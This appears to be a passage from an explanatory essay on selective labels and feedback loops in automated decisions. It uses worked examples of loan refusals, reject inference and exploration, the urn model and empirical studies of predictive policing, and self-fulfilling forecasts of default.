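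When the lender let the threshold settle every application, it solved the problem of hidden information for new loans. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that outcomes are missing at random if a lender always follows the same scorecard, because only the recorded details affect the decision. But the threshold also removed the overlap between approved and refused applicants, because the lender now approves nobody below 0.80. A common correction is to give more weight to the approved applicants who most resemble the refused ones, which cannot help where nobody was approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* likewise argues that standard corrections often fail even when decision-makers had no hidden information.

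In some fields, the unrecorded outcome still exists. A patient who never has a test either has the disease or does not, and a trader who declines to buy can still watch the price. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) checks an automated trading system's refusals this way. For Joan no such outcome exists, so any figure for her repayment is a claim about what she would have done.

### Ten loans and no more

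Suppose, for simplicity, that the lender used each group's past repayment rate as the score for everyone in it. One group received only ten of the hand-approved loans, and seven of those borrowers repaid, so the estimate is 70%, although 85% of the group would repay. The gap is ordinary bad luck, since about 18% of groups with a true rate of 85% would have seven or fewer repayments in ten loans. But the threshold is 80%, so the lender refuses everyone in the group. Six months later the analysts have no new loans from the group to add, so the estimate is still 70%.

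Lending to fifty randomly chosen members of the group would probably end this. On average, 42.5 of them would repay and 7.5 would default, which would bring the record to 49.5 repaid out of 60, or 82.5%, though there is about a one in five chance that the estimate would still fall short of 80%. At $900 earned on each repaid loan and $3,600 lost on each default, the lender would on average earn $38,250 and lose $27,000, finishing $11,250 ahead. But the managers cannot know this in advance. If their estimate of 70% were right, the same fifty loans would lose $22,500 on average, so they would expect that loss when somebody proposed the test.

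Another group may have a true repayment rate of 70%, even though nine of its first ten borrowers repaid. The lender keeps lending to it. After fifty more loans, of which about 35 are repaid, the record is 44 out of 60, or 73%, and the lender stops. New loans correct an estimate that is too high, but a group whose estimate is too low gets no new loans, so the errors that last are mostly against applicants. In a benefits office that records outcomes only for the claims it checks, the lasting errors mostly favour claimants. Officials won't discover fraud in a group they never check, but they will find out that a group they wrongly suspect is honest, if they record their findings fairly.

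Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, model a lender that approves only people who score above a threshold. They prove that the lender comes to overestimate the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers, because low scorers never enter its data. The lender can then set its threshold too high.

A real formula draws on all the loans together, so loans to other people can change Joan's score, possibly for the worse, even while the lender refuses her. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case in which every applicant would repay, but 10% have a feature coded as +1 and the other 90% have it coded as −1. The formula multiplies this feature by a single weight, so whatever raises one group's score lowers the other's. Starting from any positive weight, the lender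 approves only the +1 group, sees all of them repay, and so increases the weight as far as the formula permits, which gives the other 90% the lowest possible scores. If the lender could see every outcome, it would set the weight to zero and approve everybody.

A less crude formula would avoid this particular trap. But the example still proves that retraining only on approved applicants can leave a model as far from the right answer as its formula allows, even when predictions don't affect how people behave.

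### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Before the lender automated its decisions, the differences among its underwriters gave it useful evidence. Suppose it assigned files at random, and one underwriter approved 90 of every 100 applicants while another approved 60. Both saw a similar mix of applicants, so the lenient underwriter's records include people the strict one would have refused.

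*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes a test called contraction, which uses such differences. An analyst starts with the lenient underwriter's 90 approved applicants, removes the 30 whom the model scores as riskiest, and compares defaults among the remaining 60 with defaults among the strict underwriter's 60. All of these outcomes are on record, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what any refused applicant would have done. If fewer of the model's 60 defaulted, its selection from a similar pool was better. The comparison works even if the underwriters had information that the model lacked.

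American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial by predicting what they would do if released, but jailing a defendant prevents anyone from checking that prediction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies these decisions using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, following an algorithm's ranking of defendants cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, but the reductions held for every category of crime, including violent crime, and were compatible with smaller racial disparities. No court had put the policy into practice.

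The same reasoning can expose bias among lenders. If loan examiners demand more of one group, the applicants from that group who are barely approved should be unusually profitable. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2019), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues tested this at a high-cost British lender that assigned applications to examiners almost at random. They found bias against immigrants and older applicants when they measured long-run profit. They found none when they used the firm's own short-run measure of examiner performance, so the firm could have checked its figures for years without noticing the bias.

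These comparisons depend on cases being assigned to decision-makers more or less at random, and they provide no evidence about groups that even the most lenient underwriter refused. A lender with one formula and one threshold has no lenient underwriter to compare with stricter ones, so when Joan's lender automated its decisions, it gave up the variation that could have revealed its mistakes.

Differences among lenders can partly replace that variation. Hair, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs*, studied small-business owners whose applications went to several lenders. Younger owners were more likely to be approved by lenders that considered recent cash flow in the business's bank account. This comparison identifies people who would be approved if a lender used different inputs, but approval is not evidence that they would repay.

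### Filling the gap by calculation

Lenders have long tried to estimate the missing outcomes from the ones they have, a practice known as reject inference. In the simplest form, analysts use the model built on approved applicants to score the refused ones, label each as good or bad by score, and retrain the model with these labels included. In a more cautious form, they assume that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same score, by a margin they choose. Neither form adds evidence about refused applicants, so the accuracy of the result depends on what the analysts assume about them.

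Checking a lender's refusals with a model built on its approvals can easily become circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small Malaysian businesses that was built on approved loans and then applied to 264 refused applicants. The model classed 256 of them as high risk, 8 as medium and none as low. *AI-BAAM* presents this as an indication that the refusals "were not arbitrary". The refusals may well have been sound, but the model was built only on the kind of applicant the lender already favoured, so its agreement with the lender is weak evidence that they were.

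*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank's records of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted, and declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. The paper notes earlier doubts about reject inference, which estimates how declined applicants would have repaid. It cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender keeps retraining its model, such methods can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases the model catches, collapses.

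Kozodoi and colleagues used a rarer kind of data, loans that a lender had approved at random. Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications this way, and 66% of them went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved normally. This suggests that most of Monedo's refusals were justified, contrary to the assumption that refused applicants are usually creditworthy. But including applicants Monedo would normally refuse can't explain the whole gap. Monedo normally approved about 69% of applications, so even if every loan to the other applicants had gone bad, the overall rate would have been about 58%. The random sample must have differed in some other way too, perhaps in when Monedo made the loans.

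With this sample the researchers could check the usual corrections against real outcomes. Reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve the model. They had more success estimating how well an existing model would perform on all applicants. Their method fills in the missing outcomes many times, using prior estimates of each refused applicant's risk, and averages the results. The typical error of the estimate fell from 0.123 to 0.011 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones. They calculate that using the better estimates to decide how many people to approve could raise profit by about 8%.

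Analysts who distrust all such assumptions can report a range instead of a single figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits for cases where decision-makers saw more than the records contain, and gives exact answers only where outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap. Valdrighi and colleagues use ranges to train a model, fitting it to real outcomes for approved applicants and to the worst plausible outcome for each refused one. This keeps the model within a calculable distance of the one they would get with full information. That distance grows with the number of refusals and the width of the ranges. A range from 0 to 100% is always correct, but it adds very little information to the training.

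### Lending in order to find out

The remaining remedy is to create the missing outcomes. A lender can approve a random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay, rather than relying on assumptions about them. In experiments on three real datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2–5% of refused applicants was enough to diagnose how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. They also found that a lender would reject the test if it considered only its model's accuracy, but would choose it if it considered the quality of its refusals. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random lowered the collector's score by only about half a percent, though the simulation did not estimate the full effect on cash.

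Diagnosing the loop is easier than correcting a particular mistake. If Joan's lender approves at random 3% of the 10,000 people it would otherwise refuse each year, it makes 300 extra loans a year. A group that accounts for 1% of those people would get three of the loans each year, so the lender would need almost seventeen years to make the fifty loans in the example.

An exploration bonus directs the test to the groups the lender knows least about. The lender adds an amount to each group's estimated repayment rate that reflects how uncertain the estimate is, then compares the total with the threshold. One simple choice is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed repayment rate and *n* the number of loans. For a group with seven repayments in ten loans, the bonus is about 0.145, which raises its total from 0.70 to 0.845, enough for the lender to approve its loans.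 For a group with 700 repayments in 1,000 loans, the bonus is under 0.015, and the lender still refuses it. If the small group's true repayment rate is 70%, its total will have dropped to about 0.76 after sixty loans, and the lender will refuse it again, now on the evidence of sixty loans rather than ten.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) applied this idea to how a large American company chose whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It compared the company's recruiters with a standard model, which picked the applicants most likely to be hired, and with a model that also gave a bonus to applicants whose chances were more uncertain.

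| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Although it had no diversity target, the exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants, because the company had less experience of people like them. The standard model's choices led to more hires per interview than the exploring model's, but both models did far better than the recruiters.

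The researchers faced selective labels themselves, because nobody knew whether an applicant who was never interviewed would have been hired. First, they looked only at interviewed applicants and found that those with high model scores were much more likely to be hired. Next, they estimated outcomes for the others from interviewed applicants with similar details, which produced the hiring rates in the table. This assumes that recruiters had no important hidden information, which is plausible because they saw little beyond the same résumés. Finally, they used the random assignment of applicants to lenient and strict screeners. The applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, so the screeners do not seem to have been spotting promise that was missing from the data.

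A job offer is still the company's judgement of an applicant, so the models may have learned its interviewers' preferences as well as the applicants' ability. Somewhat reassuringly, for the small number of hires with performance ratings, the models' scores matched later ratings and promotions better than scores from a model of the recruiters' choices did.

Yang and colleagues instead limit the cost of exploration by setting a second, lower threshold. A lender might approve everyone above 0.80, a random share of applicants between 0.70 and 0.80 (Joan's group), and nobody below 0.70. They prove that this can correct the estimates, but only if the scores follow a distribution with a single peak and a shape the lender already knows. Without that assumption, the lender still cannot learn whether people below 0.70 would repay. They also suggest offering a smaller loan first, though this would not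 pay for Joan's van. The lender would lose less if the borrower defaulted, but would also learn less, because someone might repay $500 on time and default on $6,000.

### Whether it is fair to experiment on applicants

People could object to a lender approving applicants at random to learn from them, because two applicants with identical details could get different answers. Borrowers who defaulted would have debts they could not pay and a damaged credit record, while the lender kept the information. They would not know they had taken part in a test unless the lender told them.

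But refusing everyone is unfair too when the refusal is based on ten old loans. Members of the group cannot change the lender's mind, because it would accept only a repayment record as evidence and it refuses them the loans they need to build one. Li summed up the case for exploration, in remarks reported by MIT Sloan, as "you never know if you don't try". A random draw at least gives each of them some chance of a loan, and it allows for the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

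This reply is strong for the group with ten loans but weak for the group with a thousand, because the lender has good evidence for refusing them. An exploration bonus accounts for that difference better than random acceptance does. The lender can also reduce the harm to borrowers by telling them about the test, absorbing the losses and not reporting defaults to the credit bureaus. It should find out how borrowers fare as well as whether they repay. *Profits and social impacts* draws on lending experiments in three countries with applicants near the approval threshold, including microloans to entrepreneurs in the Philippines. The experiments measured borrowers' incomes as well as lenders' profits.

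The complaint has more force where a mistake would harm somebody else. A lender that approves some applicants it would normally refuse, to test its judgement, risks mostly its own money and the borrower's credit record, but a court that released defendants at random would put other people in danger. For bail, the better method is to compare judges who already differ in how often they release defendants, because it relies on releases that the courts have already made.

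## How predictive policing can confirm its own forecasts

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. A lender that refuses Joan gets no record of how her loan would have turned out, whereas a police force gets records from every district, but more from those where it sends more officers. If the force patrols the places with the most recorded crime, its officers notice offences there that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and these new records lead it to send the next patrols back to the same places.

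The strength of this loop depends on how crimes enter the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Patrol routes directly affect only the discovered incidents. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%. The mix varies by offence because burglary victims usually have a reason to call the police and people at a drug deal don't.

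### An urn with two colours

Ensign and colleagues model the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for one district, East, and black balls for another, West. Each day:

1. The force draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends its only officer to the district of that colour.
2. If the officer finds an incident, the force adds another ball of the same colour. If not, it leaves the urn alone.

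The share of red balls is the force's current estimate of East's share of crime. Suppose that the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and that an officer has a 50% chance of finding an incident in either district. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Red and black balls | Chance of going East | District drawn | Incident found | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | East | Yes | 2 and 1 |
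| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | East | No | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 67% | East | Yes | 3 and 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 75% | West | Yes | 3 and 2 |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 60% | East | Yes | 4 and 2 |

Because the force counts incidents but not visits, it now estimates that East has two-thirds of the crime, although the districts are identical. Its officer found three incidents in four visits to East and one in one visit to West, so the results per visit give no reason to think East is worse.

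If the true rates are equal, East's share eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. On average, then, the loop preserves an old imbalance between equal districts without enlarging it, however long patrolling continues.

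Now suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to East and 11% of visits to West. If patrols were proportional to crime, 52.4% of them would go to West, but Ensign and colleagues prove that West's share tends to 100%. A visit to West is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to East, and each ball added for West makes another visit there more likely.

The proof shows where the urn ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. Without chance variation, West's count grows roughly as East's count to the power of 1.1. West would therefore not have nine times as many balls as East until East had about 9¹⁰, or 3.5 billion. Over any realistic period, early luck and old imbalances would matter far more than a difference of one percentage point.

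The busier area takes over faster when the difference between the areas is larger and when old incidents drop out of the data, because new balls then shift the proportions more. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. One area had 2.82 incidents a day and the other had 3.69, so the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100%.

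### Residents' reports and the proposed correction

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they add balls for a district even on days when no officer goes there. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the result. For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, giving reports only a tenth of the total weight lowers West's eventual share from 100% to about 62%. With equal weights for reported and discovered incidents, the share is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. Equal weights would give the busier of the two Oakland areas about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. The error never quite disappears, but "runaway" no longer describes it well. These figures assume that residents everywhere report crimes at the true rate.

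Under the proposed correction, when the officer discovers an incident, the force draws a second ball and adds a new ball to the urn only if the second one is the other colour. With four red balls and two black, the officer goes East two times in three, and a discovery there adds a ball one time in three. For West, these chances are reversed. Their product is 2/9 in both districts, so extra patrols do not earn a district extra balls, and new balls arrive in proportion to the true rates. When residents' reports also enter the urn, the force applies this filter only to discovered incidents and counts reports from the unvisited district in full.

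A lender makes a similar adjustment when it calculates a repayment rate. If it ranked groups of applicants by how many loans they had repaid, it would keep lending to whichever group it had lent to most.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on the algorithm of PredPol, then one of the best-known products of this kind. PredPol adapted its method from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. The expected crime rate in area *r* at time *t* is

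λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum covers its past incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω. In 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts swung widely and did not settle at the right proportions. The corrected ones varied around the right proportions, with a lot of noise. The correction filters the data before the software receives it, so a police force could apply it without the vendor's code.

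The solution from Ensign and colleagues adjusts only for where officers go. If officers search people more aggressively in East, or if people in West have stopped calling the police, the incident rates themselves are wrong. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail.

### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, described in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To test whether police records reflect where crime happens, they needed a measure of crime that did not depend on the police. They chose drug use because people report it in a national health survey. They estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid by combining the 2011 survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics.

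Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, apart from differences in population density, but in 2010 two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have selected each square for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

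This first result shows the algorithm reproducing a bias in the records without a feedback loop. To test the loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which they raised the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The forecasts became more and more concentrated on the places already selected. No real officer followed these forecasts, and the 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to extra records but not how many extra records real patrols would create.

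PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crimes. A company representative said in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defence of the product, but in making it the company concedes that the feedback loop is a danger for crimes that police mostly discover themselves.

In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replies that residents' reports can be biased too. To the objection that people do not always take drugs where they live, she answers that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. This is incomplete, because a nightclub is indoors but may be far from a user's home. But the second simulation doesn't depend on her answer, because the forecasts would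 become more concentrated wherever the drug users lived.

### The Los Angeles experiment

Officers followed PredPol's algorithm in a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, they received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol for burglary, car theft and theft from cars when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or one of the division's crime analysts, and the officers did not know which.

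*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. The total number of arrests in each division did not differ significantly either, but inside the boxes there were roughly twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days.

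| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The researchers attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's better choice of places, since its boxes also contained two to three times as much recorded crime. That is probably right for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. But the calculation assumes that recorded crime equals actual crime, which is the point in dispute. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, as Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published version.

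The trial was a sound test of whether the algorithm's maps changed the racial mix of arrests compared with the analysts' maps, though there were few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one. The trial also could not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. According to The Markup (2021), the founders' point was that the software did no worse than people. Brantingham and colleagues say that the study cannot show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased in general, and that it did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

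The trial was also badly suited to finding a feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated from day to day in the same streets. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted the records, the analysts would have worked from the same distorted records, so comparing the days would not have revealed the distortion. Testing for a loop would require some divisions to use only the algorithm for years while others never used it.

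The two studies are compatible because Lum and Isaac examined drug crime, which police mostly discover, while Brantingham and colleagues examined property crime, which victims mostly report. Brantingham and colleagues accept that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system forecasts arrests or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

Victims' reports can also bias predictions without a feedback loop. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, a model trained on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people seldom reported crimes, which left residents there with too little policing.

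### Comparing the software with ordinary crime maps

Police concentrated patrols on high-crime areas, a practice called hot spots policing, long before they had forecasting software. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with PredPol's algorithm in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting rates. Each day's patrol locations depended on crimes that earlier patrols had detected and, in half the settings, on a random 40% of crimes that residents reported.

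Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and in most of them it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods. However, Semsar and colleagues conclude that it amplified bias faster, so its advantage might not last beyond 300 days. The comparison depends on the measure. In five of the eight settings, the racial gap in patrols changed fastest with a crime map that used only the last month of data, which fits the urn's behaviour when old incidents disappear.

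In some settings, unlike in Oakland, patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods. The feedback loop magnifies whatever imbalance the early data contain, so where the extra patrols go depends on the city. The findings suggest that a police force could stop buying forecasts, return to its old maps and still have the same problem.

### Checking a forecast after the police have acted on it

If officers patrol a box where the software predicted crime and none occurs, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred somebody. Measuring accuracy therefore requires forecasts that the police ignored. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) found such forecasts in Plainfield, New Jersey. The city had bought software from PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, but said it rarely used the software to direct patrols.

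The Markup examined 23,631 forecasts from 2018 for boxes in Plainfield that no patrol had visited. Of the forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6% matched a reported crime of that type at the right time and place. For burglary, the figure was 0.1%. These rates are low partly because there were far more forecasts than crimes. The software made 5,722 forecasts of robbery or assault in a period with only 139 such reports, so even if each crime had matched exactly one box, the rate would have been 2.4%. The share of crimes that were forecast is more informative. It was 10%, or 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types the forecasts covered. Judging that share requires a comparison with the same number of boxes chosen by an analyst. In Los Angeles the algorithm did better than analysts in such a comparison, but Plainfield had no analysts' boxes to compare.

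Several police forces have stopped using such systems. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, citing the cost during the pandemic. Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing the same year over concerns about racial bias. Elgin, Illinois, also dropped the software, and its police chief wrote that officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a similar product. Cost and doubts about usefulness contributed to these decisions, so they are weak evidence of a runaway feedback loop.

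### The law and current programmes

Some systems make forecasts about people instead of places. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing crimes. Lum and Isaac write that McDaniel was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" compiled from arrest data and locations. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

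Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not ban systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The European Commission's guidelines also treat forecasts about places as generally outside the ban. The Act might prohibit a list of suspects that software compiled from people's characteristics, but it would usually permit a system like PredPol, the kind for which the feedback loop is best documented. People can also dispute the meaning of "solely", as they do with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

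British police are expanding their use of AI. In January 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million for the PoliceAI programme across the 43 forces of England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, a campaign notice. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes plans for a national hub that would speed up investigations and automate paperwork, which could free 3,000 officers for frontline duties. Most of this is not forecasting, but SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists predicting crime hotspots among the applications already under way. In August 2025 the government also announced an AI crime map of England and Wales, which it wants in operation by 2030. UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2026) reports that the Home Affairs Committee began examining in November whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits.

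US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass names to local police, who stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. 404 Media uncovered the practice, according to a September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page. If police search only the drivers these units select, they will find contraband only among those drivers. The finds could make the selection look successful even if searching randomly chosen drivers would have produced as many.

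### Telling a runaway loop from a damped one

A loop is most likely to run away when a force relies on crimes that its officers discover, counts them without adjusting for patrols, and quickly discards old data. Residents' reports can damp the loop, and so can diminishing returns, since each extra officer in the same place finds fewer additional crimes. In the Baltimore simulation, one officer detects a nearby crime 50% of the time, two detect it 75% of the time and three 87.5%. Deterrence can also damp the loop, because if patrols prevent crime, fewer crimes are recorded in the patrolled area and the next forecast sends officers elsewhere. In Los Angeles, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's patrols and 3.5% with the analysts' patrols, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the algorithm's patrols worked better.

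Patrols raise the number of recorded crimes by discovering them and lower it by deterring them, so the total alone is not enough to tell which is happening. A force would also need to record whether an officer or a resident reported each incident, and how long officers spent in each area. Suppose recorded crime in East doubles. If patrol hours also doubled while residents' calls stayed level, the increase probably comes from the extra patrols. If calls doubled while patrol hours stayed level, crime has probably risen. Few outsiders can currently make this comparison. Plainfield was the only one of the 38 jurisdictions in The Markup's original investigation to provide enough data on patrol visits, and its crime reports did not show who had reported each incident.

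Calls are also a biased measure of crime. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews evidence that people report more crime when they regard the police as legitimate. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce calls from East even as crime there rose. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes checking whether an area's pattern of reports resembles that of similar areas. An auditor could use an unusual pattern to decide where to look, but not to work out how much crime was missing from the reports. Surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime do not depend on police records, but national surveys are usually too small to describe a single neighbourhood.

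A force could also send a small share of its patrols to places chosen at random, much as a lender can approve some applicants at random. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who went to a random district every day would eventually learn the true crime rates, provided crime is equally easy to find everywhere. But random patrols would expose some residents to more policing than forecast-based patrols would.

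## Predictions that help to make themselves true

Patrols mostly change which crimes the police record, but a forecast can also change the event it is about. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His classic case was a bank run, in which depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. He meant a false belief that prompts behaviour which "makes the originally false conception come true". *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) uses a wider definition, on which a prediction is self-fulfilling if its outcome comes about because of how somebody used it, whether or not the prediction was false at first.

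One of their examples is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. They gave the children at an elementary school an intelligence test and told the teachers that it identified pupils who were about to "bloom". In fact they had picked these pupils, about 20% of the children, at random. Eight months later the named children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others, though later reviewers cautioned against overstating the size of such effects. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder work, which changes the pupil, or may mark more generously, which changes only the record. Extra patrols that find more crime also change only the record, but a lender that charges Joan more because it expects her to default can make her more likely to default.

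### Why accuracy stops being evidence

King and Mertens imagine police captains whose software, because of a bug, forecasts high-crime areas essentially at random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record extra crime, so the forecasts seem right. A second changes which officers patrol those areas but not how many. She finds no more crime there than elsewhere and asks what is wrong with the software. A third moves officers out of the predicted areas to spare them stress, and also finds that the forecasts fail. All three captains have equally worthless forecasts, but the first gets at most a weak error signal and may even come to trust the software more.

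Accuracy is normally evidence of knowledge because an ignorant forecaster would be wrong more often. That reasoning fails when a forecast causes the outcome it predicts. In the extreme case, a lender's forecasts would fulfil themselves completely, so that a group forecast to default at any given rate would default at exactly that rate. The lender could forecast a 50% default rate for everybody and half would default, or forecast 5% and 5% would default. Either forecast would be perfectly calibrated but contain no information about the borrowers.

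Here the lender has an outcome for every borrower, unlike in the case of Joan's refusal, where it had none. All the outcomes match the forecast, but the lender has no evidence of what the same borrowers would have done under a different forecast.

Economists first worried about forecasts that defeat themselves. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, however they affect the outcome, as long as outcomes stay within a fixed range. But he shows that they can be as bad as any forecast available.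 A model can pass every statistical test of calibration, and so seem to have no influence on the data, while explaining none of the differences between people, as with the lender that forecasts 50% for everybody.

Self-fulfilling predictions also make it harder to find anyone who will take responsibility for the result. According to King and Mertens, the people who make a prediction and the people who rely on it both tend to treat the outcome as independent of what they do, so neither expects to have to justify it. This mistake is easier to make when the people who build models are separated from those who use them, as business advice often recommends.

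### A forecast that raises the interest rate

Suppose the lender stops refusing people and instead charges them according to risk. For applicants who scored exactly 0.80, the model forecasts a 20% chance of default. Suppose also that the share of this group who actually default is 0.06 + 0.4*p*, where *p* is the forecast. Then 6% would default even at the rate the lender offers its safest customers, and each increase of ten percentage points in the forecast raises the interest rate enough to add four percentage points of defaults.

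The analysts refit the model after each batch of loans and use the observed default rate as the next forecast.

| Batch | Forecast | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% |

The lender gets an error signal at first, since it forecast 20% and saw 14%. Each refit removes 60% of the remaining gap between the forecast and 10%, so retraining corrects most of the original mistake. The signal disappears only when the forecast reaches 10%, because 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.10 is 0.10. In a case like this one, King and Mertens' claim that self-fulfilling predictions give no error signal therefore holds fully only at the end of the process.

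The final forecast is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find no error. But the forecast itself causes four of the ten percentage points, because of every 1,000 borrowers in the group, 100 default, and 40 of those would have repaid at the lowest rate. That doesn't prove the lender should charge the lowest rate, since somebody would still have to cover the losses from the other 60 defaults. But the managers cannot weigh the higher rate against the harm it does if they believe that these borrowers have a 10% risk of default whatever rate they are charged.

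### Stable and optimal models

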